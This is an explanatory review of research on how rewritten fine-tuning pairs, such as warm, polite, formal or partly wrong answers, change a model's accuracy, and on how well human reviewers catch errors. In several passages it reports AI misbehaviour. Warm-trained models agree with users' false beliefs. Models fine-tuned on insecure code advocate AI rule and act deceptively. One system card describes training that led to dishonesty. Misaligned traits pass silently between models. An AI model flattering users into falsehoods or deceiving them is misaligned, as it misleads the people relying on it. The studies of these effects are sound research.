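On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than ten percentage points after warmth training. Across all models and conditions, about a third of the increases reached ten points, nearly all of them in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, and the largest was 27.5. When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed for the other two. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described warm chatbots in a release as "up to 30% less accurate", which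 is fair for the worst case, but a typical builder should expect a smaller drop.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the warm models' errors. They first tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The warm models scored nearly the same as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of knowledge therefore can't explain the errors of the other four models, and a builder who ran only these standard tests would have seen nothing wrong with those four.

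Answer length explained little of the effect of warm training. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on this version. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, and the cold models did better than the warm ones by a statistically significant margin in 79% of the comparisons. Training on these conversations is therefore not enough by itself to cause the damage seen in the warm models.

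The comparison between warm and cold training was less controlled for GPT-4o. Its cold training was unstable, so the researchers lowered the learning rate for that run, which controls how much each step changes the model. A lower rate would reduce the harm from training in any style.

The cold style was not a neutral baseline either. In the earlier version's figures, cold training hardly changed Qwen's accuracy but raised Llama 70B's by 4 to 8 percentage points over the untrained model. Part of the gap between warm and cold Llama 70B is therefore due to cold rewriting improving accuracy.

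Finally, the researchers skipped the training and used a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell again, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. When the question included a false belief and no other context, Qwen's accuracy dropped by 9.3 points and Llama 70B's barely changed. On plain questions, Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points. This control used no rewritten answers, so warmth can reduce accuracy without faulty training pairs, but the pairs in the main experiment may still have had faults.

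### How good the rewrites were

GPT-4o may have changed facts while making the answers warmer, and the models may simply have learned its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with their originals "to verify the transformations" but do not report what they found. In the earlier version of the paper, they say the check was meant to ensure "task completion", which may mean only that the rewrites had become warm. Even if all 50 were faithful, a sample of that size could not rule out roughly 200 faulty answers among the 3,667.

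Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also had GPT-4o rewrite shared ChatGPT conversations. They checked 100 of the results by hand and judged that 95 preserved the content. GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages as well as the answers, so it had more chances to alter something than in the Oxford project, but an error rate of a few per cent in the Oxford data would not be surprising.

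The cold control makes factual errors from rewriting an unlikely main cause of the warm models' worse results. According to the earlier version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewrite had changed a date or a dose, the second would usually have kept the mistake. Yet the models trained on the cold answers did well. This argument doesn't cover cases where the first rewrite turned a flat correction into sympathetic agreement, because the second would have removed the sympathy and perhaps the agreement too.

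The prompt also makes it harder to define a faithful rewrite, because it requires the chatbot to add reassurance that was not in the original answer. For example, "No, the Earth is not flat" might become "I can see why you'd wonder about that, and the Earth is not flat". The facts are the same, so a reviewer who compares only facts would accept the pair. A reviewer using a strict definition of faithfulness would reject it because of the added reassurance.

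Training a model to open its answers by validating the user can do harm even if each training example is harmless. When a user states a false belief, the model starts validating before it gets to the facts, and agreement then follows more naturally than contradiction. This mechanism is plausible but untested. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models have already learned from human writing that warmth and honesty often conflict, and that fine-tuning strengthens this association.

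The study therefore gives good reason to think that question-answer pairs can teach a harmful habit even if each one passes a factual check, though it can't prove this without a fuller check of the pairs. Reading more of them would have settled whether the facts were intact, but it probably would not have revealed the habit, which appeared only when the researchers tested the trained models with messages expressing false beliefs and sadness.

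### Training on the answers without rewriting them

The Oxford study did not train a model on the original answers, a comparison that a builder would want. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each of three versions. One version kept the original answers, and one used warm rewrites. In the third, the tone depended on the request: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm for correcting a user, professional for medical, legal and other high-stakes subjects, and warm only for emotional ones.

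| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone varied by request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 48.3 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 68.0 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 49.7 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

*Average score of the three models, in per cent.*

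On the three factual tests, training on the original answers did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth. However, they find that uniform warmth does somewhat worse than tone that varies by request.

This is a serious objection, but their experiment differs from the Oxford one in ways that limit what it can refute. After training on the original answers, two of their three models scored much lower on arithmetic, while the Oxford models kept their arithmetic ability. Their training evidently caused a general decline that the Oxford training mostly did not. They also measured some abilities very differently. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B scored 39% on GSM8K in their tests and 77% in Oxford's.

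Their factual tests were also less suited to finding the Oxford effect. TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple choice, so an answer had little room to begin with sympathy and end in agreement. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, language research and politics. All three models sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training, so warm training could hardly have raised that rate. Nobody appears to have repeated Oxford's false-belief questions on models trained with the unrewritten answers.

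The cold control partly answers Shi and colleagues, since a mismatch between conversations and tests should have hurt the cold models too. Together, the two studies support the claim that warm answers are worse training material than cold ones, at least for some models and when users express feelings or false beliefs. They don't show how much worse warm answers are than the original ones. A builder can find out by training separately on the original and warm pairs, which also shows whether the original pairs themselves do damage.

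### Warm, polite and formal answers

Many builders want their model to give courteous or professional answers without sounding like a close friend. Some invented versions of the Raspberry Pi reply show that these are different changes.

| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rough | "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply" |
| Formal | "The probable cause is undervoltage. A 3-ampere supply is advisable." |
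| Polite | "This is probably undervoltage. Please try a 3-ampere supply." |
| Warm | "That sounds so frustrating! It's probably undervoltage, so let's get you a 3-ampere supply." |

Formality is a matter of vocabulary and grammar, so a formal answer can still be rude. Politeness shows consideration for the person asking. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which describes a method for removing unwanted manners from a model, defines a courteous assistant as one that can be firm or corrective while remaining considerate, and distinguishes courtesy from "empty pleasantries or excessive reassurance". A warm reply responds to the user's feelings and suggests a personal bond, neither of which politeness requires.

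The Oxford researchers used a rewriting prompt that specified an informal style, including contractions, so a builder who makes answers more formal is doing the opposite. Formal or distant writing also tends to score low on the researchers' measure of warmth, which uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate whether a text is more probable after words like "My friend said" or after words like "The stranger said".

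Shi and colleagues criticize this measure of warmth. It agreed with people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues separately confirmed that people found the trained models warmer. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on small differences in warmth scores than on the main result.

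The Oxford study doesn't show whether formal, courteous rewriting damages accuracy. Its cold rewrites did little harm and sometimes helped, but the cold prompt removed encouragement and asked for concise, factual answers. A builder who asks for courtesy may instead get added phrases and longer sentences.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train one copy of a model on plain answers and another on the same answers made formal and polite, then give both the Oxford questions. The nearest evidence on politeness comes from Shi and colleagues, who gave two models system prompts ranging from a bare request for accuracy to the Oxford description of a close friend. One of the milder prompts asked for a "polite, approachable tone" and allowed an occasional "Good question!"

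| Model and prompt | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 73.2 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, polite | 74.0 | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, close friend | 62.0 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 8B, plain | 66.4 | 74.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama 8B, polite | 69.2 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama 8B, close friend | 69.2 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The polite prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score from 91.5% to 89.6% but otherwise did no harm on these three tests. The close-friend prompt lowered five of the six scores, two of them by more than 12 points. The trivia test required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of GPT-4o-mini's drop on that test may come from chattier wording. The polite prompt's results are encouraging for builders who only want a polite chatbot, but fine-tuning on thousands of polite answers may not have the same effect as a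 prompt.

Other research on politeness varies the user's tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) describes asking three models the same questions in neutral, very polite and very rude forms. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which the results depended on the model and rude questions sometimes produced better results than polite ones. Neither paper shows what a model learns from training on polite answers.

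*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports an experiment at the impolite extreme, in which fine-tuning a model on profane answers gave it an undesirable persona that went beyond the swearing. This confirms that training a model to answer in a different manner can also change its other behaviour. Ordinary courtesy is much closer to how a chatbot already answers, however, so making the answers more courteous should disturb the model less.

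The closest training experiment on formality used general text instead of question-answer pairs. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained nine models further on either formal or informal Québec French, using 30 million tokens of each. The formal text gave higher scores on a test of Québec French in almost all the models, by 5.3 points on average. The informal text lowered scores on that test in eight of the nine models but raised them on a matching test of standard French in all nine, so neither style was consistently better.

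*PersonaFactory* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on conversations in which users wrote in varied styles adapted to each user's formality far more than an ordinary Llama model did. The experiment included no tests of ability, so it can't show whether accuracy changed. It suggests that a model learns from its training data how the formality of an answer relates to the formality of the question. If a builder makes every answer formal regardless of how the question is written, the model will probably learn to stay formal with everyone.

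When a chatbot makes answers more formal, the more immediate danger may be that it changes their meaning. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a study of datasets for changing formality, found that GPT-4.1-nano distorted the meaning of some sentences when it made informal text formal. Showing the model four examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Unlike a habit of reassurance, these distortions appear in single pairs, so a reviewer who compares each answer with its original may find them.

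### Keeping warmth without the agreement

Some builders need a warm model, for instance to support people in distress, and have to train it to be warm without also training it to agree with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, including examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or using a training method that rewards warmth and accuracy together.

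Cheung and Yang tried something close to the first suggestion. They reasoned that in ordinary warm training data the user is usually pleasant and the assistant usually complies, so the data never combines warmth with resistance. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be less agreeable (more sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure) and the answers to be warm while calming the user down. For comparison, they used the Oxford method, which changed only the answers, to make a second dataset from the same conversations.

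The researchers trained four small models on each dataset, then tried to get harmful answers out of them. The Oxford method made two of the four models comply with more of the direct harmful requests than before training. The new method lowered compliance in all four, and also reduced harmful output on a second test with more devious prompts. Training on a third dataset, in which the researchers had changed only the users' messages, restored most of the safety but left two of the four models less warm than before training.

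After Cheung and Yang allowed for the number of tests, the improvement over the Oxford method was statistically significant in three of eight comparisons. With mental-health conversations, it was significant in five of eight. But the trained models scored 1.5 to 3.9 points lower on MMLU than the untrained models.

Cheung and Yang's scoring method may make a warm model that apologizes often look safer than it is. A program counted an answer to a direct request as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In their example of a warm refusal, the model apologizes, says it isn't sure what the user means by torturing someone, and offers to help if the user explains. They also did not test factual accuracy or false beliefs, so nobody knows whether their method prevents the errors found at Oxford.

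The evidence on honesty favors varying the tone by request over making every answer warm. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, models trained on varied tone averaged 70% on MASK, compared with 55% for models trained on uniformly warm answers. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. The two groups scored about the same on the factual tests.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 questions from the same kinds of task as their tests, with new answers from GPT-4o. This time, training on uniformly warm answers barely changed arithmetic, trivia and medical scores, but honesty under pressure fell in all three models, from an average of 50% to 35%. When the tone varied by request, honesty averaged 52%. So even in a study that defends warmth, applying it everywhere seems to have made models less honest under pressure. However,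 the honesty test, MASK, has only 125 questions. Training on varied tones also lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 43% to 32%, so this remedy may have drawbacks.

Training on the varied tones, which included several hundred examples of firm correction, left much of Llama's sycophancy in place. It raised the share of opinion questions on which the model did not side with the user from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

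Most of the models in these experiments are small, and all date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may separate tone from content better. A builder can check this by taking a few hundred questions with known answers and asking each one twice, once plainly and once with a wrong guess and a sentence about having a bad day. If the trained model agrees with the wrong guesses more often than the original did, the most likely cause is the share of training answers that disagree with the user. That share can be very small even in a dataset with thousands of accurate, friendly answers.

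## What faulty or ordinary-looking pairs do to the trained model

A rewriter usually damages some pairs but leaves most sound, so a builder needs to know how much harm a small share of faulty pairs does. Researchers have measured this by putting known numbers of wrong answers into fine-tuning data. Others have found that pairs with no visible fault can also change a model, sometimes in ways unrelated to the subject of the data.

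### Wrong answers in known proportions

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples in each set were wrong, either obviously or subtly. An LLM judge then graded each model's answers to about 100 new questions on the same subject.

| Wrong training pairs | Code, obvious | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
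|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

*Answers that the judge graded poor or dangerous, in per cent.*

When up to a quarter of the pairs were wrong, the fine-tuned models gave hardly more bad answers than GPT-4o did before fine-tuning. This contradicts the abstract, which says that performance degrades dramatically when 10–25% of the data is incorrect.

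The models got fewer top grades after fine-tuning. GPT-4o had 89 finance answers rated "excellent" before fine-tuning and only 16 after training on data with 10% obvious errors. But it had 17 after training on data with 50% errors, so the errors can't be the main reason for the drop. The training answers may have been plainer than GPT-4o's own. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on entirely correct pairs, which would have settled this.

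Testing the models at temperature zero may also have hidden some of the damage. At that setting, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so one that has learned to give a wrong kind of answer 10% of the time will rarely give that answer. Many chatbots run at higher temperatures, where such answers would appear more often. Subtle errors look less harmful than obvious ones in most of the table, but the judge may also have missed subtle mistakes in the models' answers.

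In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), smaller shares of wrong answers harmed smaller models. The researchers trained models to find the answer to a question in a passage, and replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers with answers to other questions. Qwen2-0.5B's F1 score fell from 68.0 with clean data to 60.9, 51.9 and 49.7. Llama-2-7B's fell from 85.7 to 79.0 and 52.2, but rose to 73.9 at 40%, so the individual figures are not very reliable.

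The same researchers also put typing errors into about a tenth of the words in some of the passages, or added mistakes such as "a apple". Even with 40% of the examples altered, Qwen2 scored slightly higher than with clean text, and Llama-2 stayed within about two points of its clean-text score. Having a rewriter correct the spelling of the questions may therefore improve the model very little. The experiment did not cover typing errors in answers, which a model would learn to reproduce.

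In mathematics, accuracy declines more steadily. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K solutions. A program corrupted some of the solutions by making the working, the final answer, or both wrong. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

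Reinforcement learning then brought the models back to about 60%, regardless of what share of the solutions had been wrong. This supports the RLHF Book's remark that later training can repair noise from fine-tuning. However, the reinforcement learning relied on an automatic check of the final answer, which isn't possible for ordinary advice.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that another small model, Gemma-2B, also tolerated some flawed reasoning. When 25% of the solutions in its training data were flawed, it improved about as much as it did with correct solutions written by people. Its results then worsened steadily as the flawed share rose to 100%. The sound solutions in the mixture were written by a larger Gemma model. Ren and colleagues found that small models often learn more easily from model-written text, so the wording may have made up for some of the errors.

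### When a question and its answer no longer match

A pair can also be faulty because its two halves do not match. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) studies this in models that read a text and list certain kinds of fact, such as birth dates. When a language model writes the training texts, it sometimes includes a fact that is missing from the accompanying list.

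To imitate this, Rogulsky and colleagues kept the texts and deleted one fact from every list that had at least two, which removed 28% of the facts. The trained model then found 73.9% of the facts in new texts, down from 93.0%, because it had learned to leave some out. In longer documents the share fell from 68.8% to 29.6%, but that comparison used two versions of an existing dataset that may have differed in other ways.

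They also had Llama 2 add kinds of facts that the model was supposed to ignore, such as a city's area codes. This lowered the share by only about two points.

Rewritten questions can create the same mismatch. For example, a rewriter might turn "any idea why it reboots?" into a request for both the cause and a list of suitable cables, while the answer still covers only the cause. The trained model then learns to answer only half of a two-part question. Rogulsky and colleagues found that irrelevant additions had a small effect, but they put them in text that the model reads. Their result is less reassuring for question-answer pairs, because the model learns to write any irrelevant material that a rewriter adds to an answer.

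### True facts that the model did not know

Details that a chatbot adds to an answer can harm the trained model even when they are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models make more factual errors as the share of unfamiliar facts in their fine-tuning data rises. The chatbot is usually larger than the model being trained, so it may add a correct detail that a reviewer would approve but that the smaller model has never learned.

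Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined the effect more closely in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked a model many simple questions, such as which city is the capital of a country, 20 times each. They kept the questions it always got right and those it never got right, fine-tuned the model on 8,000 question-answer pairs of each kind, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand.

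A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes over the data, and its accuracy on the known test facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model learned the unfamiliar facts, but stayed at 96% when Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on familiar ones.

Half of that training data was unfamiliar, which is more than most polishing would add. Training on 15,000 pairs from Alpaca, the general dataset, is probably closer to ordinary use. There, accuracy on known facts rose from 82.0% before training to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5% by the end.

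One explanation for such errors is that every training pair rewards the model for giving an answer, so it learns to answer even when it lacks the information. Kaplan and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They trained the model on which countries invented places were in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. With codes, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, although the model learned just as many unfamiliar facts.

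Their account of the interference treats the model's memory as a set of links between subjects and answers. A list of numbers, *k*, represents each subject inside the model. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by approximately

change in score = η × A × (*k*_new · *k*_old)

Here η is the learning rate and A depends only on the answers. The product in brackets is large when the model represents the two subjects similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece too, while learning the same thing about a code barely affects the answer for Milan. If this is right, adding unfamiliar details about one product is most likely to damage what the model knows about similar products.

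The experiment measured lost knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to attempt questions it had never been able to answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers that went with unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those answers were hedged with "probably", the model would learn to answer unfamiliar questions tentatively, but if a rewriter had turned them into firm statements, it would learn to present its guesses as fact.

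Long answers may also encourage guessing. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on several sets of pairs, including some with long, detailed answers. In some examples, the trained model began with a correct statement and then invented details, apparently because it had learned to give answers of a certain length. Training on a simplified version of the same answers supported this explanation. A builder who asks the chatbot for fuller answers could therefore cause the trained model to make errors that appear in none of the training pairs.

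Ghosh and colleagues also report that full fine-tuning leads models to borrow words from the training data inaccurately. Part of their evidence is that about 81% of the words where a tuned model clearly departed from its original appeared somewhere in the training set. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because most common words would appear in a set of 52,000 pairs anyway.

The two studies had different results with one possible remedy, LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA models answered more accurately than fully fine-tuned ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried several versions of LoRA and still found nearly as much forgetting as with ordinary fine-tuning. The results may differ because Ghosh's LoRA models mostly learned how to begin an answer and learned few new facts.

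Kaplan and colleagues had more success when they trained only the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another. On Alpaca, accuracy on known facts ended at 86.0%. The model followed instructions slightly less well than after ordinary fine-tuning, but still better than before training. It also learned almost no new facts in their main experiment, so the method suits builders who want to change only how a model answers. For builders who also need the new facts, penalizing the model for departing from an earlier copy's predictions reduced the main loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2.

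### Effects outside the subject of the data

Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In the most alarming form of this, called emergent misalignment, faulty data on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, which Ouyang and colleagues summarize, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the models then advocated rule by AI, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively.

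Ouyang and colleagues tested their own models for the same effect by asking them general questions. The finance models gave no harmful replies when half or fewer of their training pairs were wrong.

| Wrong finance pairs | Harmful replies, obvious errors | Harmful replies, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

One of these models told a user to put out burning oil with water. Such replies may reflect a general tendency to give careless advice more than hostility, but they would be just as dangerous in a product. The models trained on code gave no harmful replies to general questions, even when 90% of that code was faulty. So the effect Betley and colleagues found depends on more than the presence of bad code, and nobody can yet predict it from the error rate alone.

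Even data without errors can have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model learned outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. One proposed explanation is that the model takes on the character of someone who would have written the training answers. Old bird names suggest a writer from another period, and a consistently stiff or servile style might likewise suggest a particular kind of writer. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary formal rewriting has such an effect.

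Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a side effect of training that was meant to be useful. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

In a simulation of running a vending-machine business, the new model no longer behaved in those ways, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. It started with $500 and, at its highest effort setting, finished the simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

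Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a business-skills dataset, whereas Anthropic mentions only training. If Anthropic used reinforcement learning, the model may have learned dishonesty because dishonesty was rewarded, which is not how it would learn from question-answer pairs. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the dishonesty came from this training. Still, Anthropic did not foresee what the training would do, even though it can test far more than most builders can.

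Reading the data may not help people much in predicting side effects. Ye and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers who read samples of fine-tuning datasets correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model. Many of the datasets were chosen because their effects were hard to foresee, so readers might do better with ordinary data.

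### Traits that pass from the rewriter

Training text can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it, a side effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, write sequences of numbers or other material that did not mention the trait. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the same liking, although no reviewer could have found it by reading them. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way.

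Cloud and colleagues did not see subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models, the pretrained models from which developers make chatbots. A builder who fine-tunes an open Llama model on text that Claude has rewritten therefore has little reason to worry about it. The trained model will still learn Claude's visible habits, such as favourite phrases, from the text.

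The risk is greater when the rewriter and the trained model start from the same base model. Suppose a company finds that its fine-tuned model flatters customers, then uses it to rewrite the training answers for a successor built on the same base. The successor might learn to flatter even if a person removed every flattering sentence from those answers. But a model that rewrites its own training answers before any fine-tuning, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, has no new trait to pass on.

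Models tend to learn more easily from wording close to their own, so pairs rewritten by a model from another family tend to be harder to learn from. If the untouched starting model is good enough at rewriting, a builder can use it instead and still avoid most of the risk. Rewriting also probably passes on less from the rewriter than free writing does, because the original answer determines much of the text, but this too needs testing.

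### Deliberate faults and accidental ones

Most of these experiments used answers whose main point was deliberately wrong. A rewriter that drops "probably" or adds "official" leaves most of the answer intact, so each such pair should do less harm. If a rewriter introduces a false fact into one answer in 20, the share of faulty answers is 5%. That is well below the share at which the models in the study by Ouyang and colleagues began to fail, and even further below the 75% at which the finance models gave harmful replies to general questions.

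Accidental errors can also be worse than planted ones because they are less random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random wrong labels but got substantially worse when the mistakes were realistic and depended on the example. When errors differ in direction, the correct pairs can outweigh them. A rewriter that makes claims more certain errs mostly in one direction, and tests by Belem and colleagues suggest that it may do so in many of the pairs.

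Average scores also reveal little about single facts. GPT-4o could resist wrong answers about finance because it already knew a good deal about it and because other pairs were right. If a fact is new to the model and appears in only one pair, there is no prior knowledge or other pair to counter an error. In the experiment with invented places, the model learned every location it was taught, up to a million.

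Suppose a shop's refund period is 14 days and a rewriter changes it to 30 in the only pair that mentions refunds. The trained model will probably tell customers they have 30 days, and no general test will show a drop in score. Among several thousand pairs, those with facts that appear nowhere else are therefore the most important to compare with their originals.

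## How well human reviewers find errors in fluent answers

A reviewer who compares a rewritten pair with its original may miss a changed detail, such as a different refund period. Researchers have tested how well people notice errors by giving them material with known errors. None of these studies seem to have used rough question-answer pairs and their polished versions, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

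### Writing training answers with wrong suggestions

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, in which 34 IBM employees wrote answers of the kind used for fine-tuning. The employees, about a quarter of them from human resources, each completed eight tasks. In each task they read a company policy document of about 550 words and a conversation that ended with a question. They also saw a language model's answer, which they could accept, edit or replace. The instructions warned that this answer might be wrong and told them to check it against the document.

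In four of the eight tasks, the suggested answer was a hallucination. Ashktorab and colleagues found these errors by searching 302 conversations for real model answers that sounded relevant but had no support in the document. According to one answer, employees could "of course" use the corporate credit card for a hotel booking, but the booking was personal and the policy called for a personal card.

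The researchers then scored each final answer on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.77 when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination.

Yet the participants rejected most of the bad suggestions. They used some part of the suggestion in 92% of the tasks with a sound one and 13% of those with a hallucinated one, although 12 of the 34 people used a hallucination at least once. Even if every answer that used a hallucination had scored zero, that would explain only about half of the drop in quality. The rest is probably due to the questions, because the same four always came with bad suggestions and may have been harder. The ideal reply to one of them, about maternity leave, was that the writer did not know and the employee should ask a manager.

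The 13% figure is therefore a better guide than the quality scores to how often people let an error through, though the rate is probably higher in a polishing project. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. The suggestions also came from Flan-T5-XXL, an early model that writes less fluently than current chatbots.

### Prompts that make people think first

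Ashktorab and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features meant to keep people from quickly accepting a suggestion. Each participant had one of them in half of their tasks. "Formulate" made people write their own answer before they saw the model's. "Read First" showed them the document before the rest of the task. "Highlight" coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the suggestion.

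None of the three prompts measurably reduced the harm from hallucinations. Average quality was slightly higher with a prompt, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). Only about 11 people used each prompt, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The participants' comments suggest some reasons. One said that the highlighting nearly always missed the passage with the answer, and another found Read First repetitive because the document appeared again on the next page. Formulate took more work, and one participant said that editing someone's work is always easier than starting from scratch.

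People sometimes adopted the model's answer even after writing their own. One participant wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information", then saw a hallucinated suggestion and submitted a paraphrase of it. Other participants combined their own answer with the model's. When the two conflicted, a model trained on the resulting pair would learn to contradict itself. For example, one final answer said that the employee could use the corporate card and then that hotel bookings for personal travel go on a personal card.

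Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that Formulate also made people more likely to use the model's text when the prompt was switched off, perhaps because they were glad to be spared the effort. People in the Formulate group used the model's text in 61% of the tasks without the prompt, compared with 42% in the Highlight group, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The researchers recommend using such prompts only where the model has low confidence in its answer.

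### Correcting answers with Google or GPT-4o

People in the IBM experiment could check facts in a short document, but reviewers of forum answers often have to look them up elsewhere. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct 150 chatbot answers in Chinese about films, history and other general subjects. Half checked facts with Google and half with a version of GPT-4o that could search and list its sources. Each person corrected 15 answers, and four people worked on each answer. They were told to keep the original structure and style and not to copy from either tool.

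| | Google | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for 15 answers | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Tokens deleted | 3,667 | 3,442 |
| Tokens inserted | 1,695 | 1,575 |

*Average per participant.*

None of these differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had expected GPT-4o to make people faster and more thorough. To explain why it didn't, they suggest that the participants were more used to search engines. They did not grade the corrected answers, so the experiment can't show whether one tool led to more accurate corrections.

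The participants' education made more difference to how much they deleted than the tool did. Those who had studied computing deleted 3,246 tokens on average, and the others, mostly from the humanities, deleted 4,068. Liu and colleagues think the humanities students knew more about the subjects of the questions. If so, knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than knowing how chatbots work, though participants who deleted more text did not necessarily find more errors.

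The researchers also compared these corrections with earlier work in which other people only highlighted the errors in the same answers. Agreement was 0.76 for correcting and 0.46 for highlighting, on a scale where 1 means that everyone agreed about every token. On average, all the people who corrected an answer agreed that 157 tokens were wrong, compared with 30 for those who highlighted.

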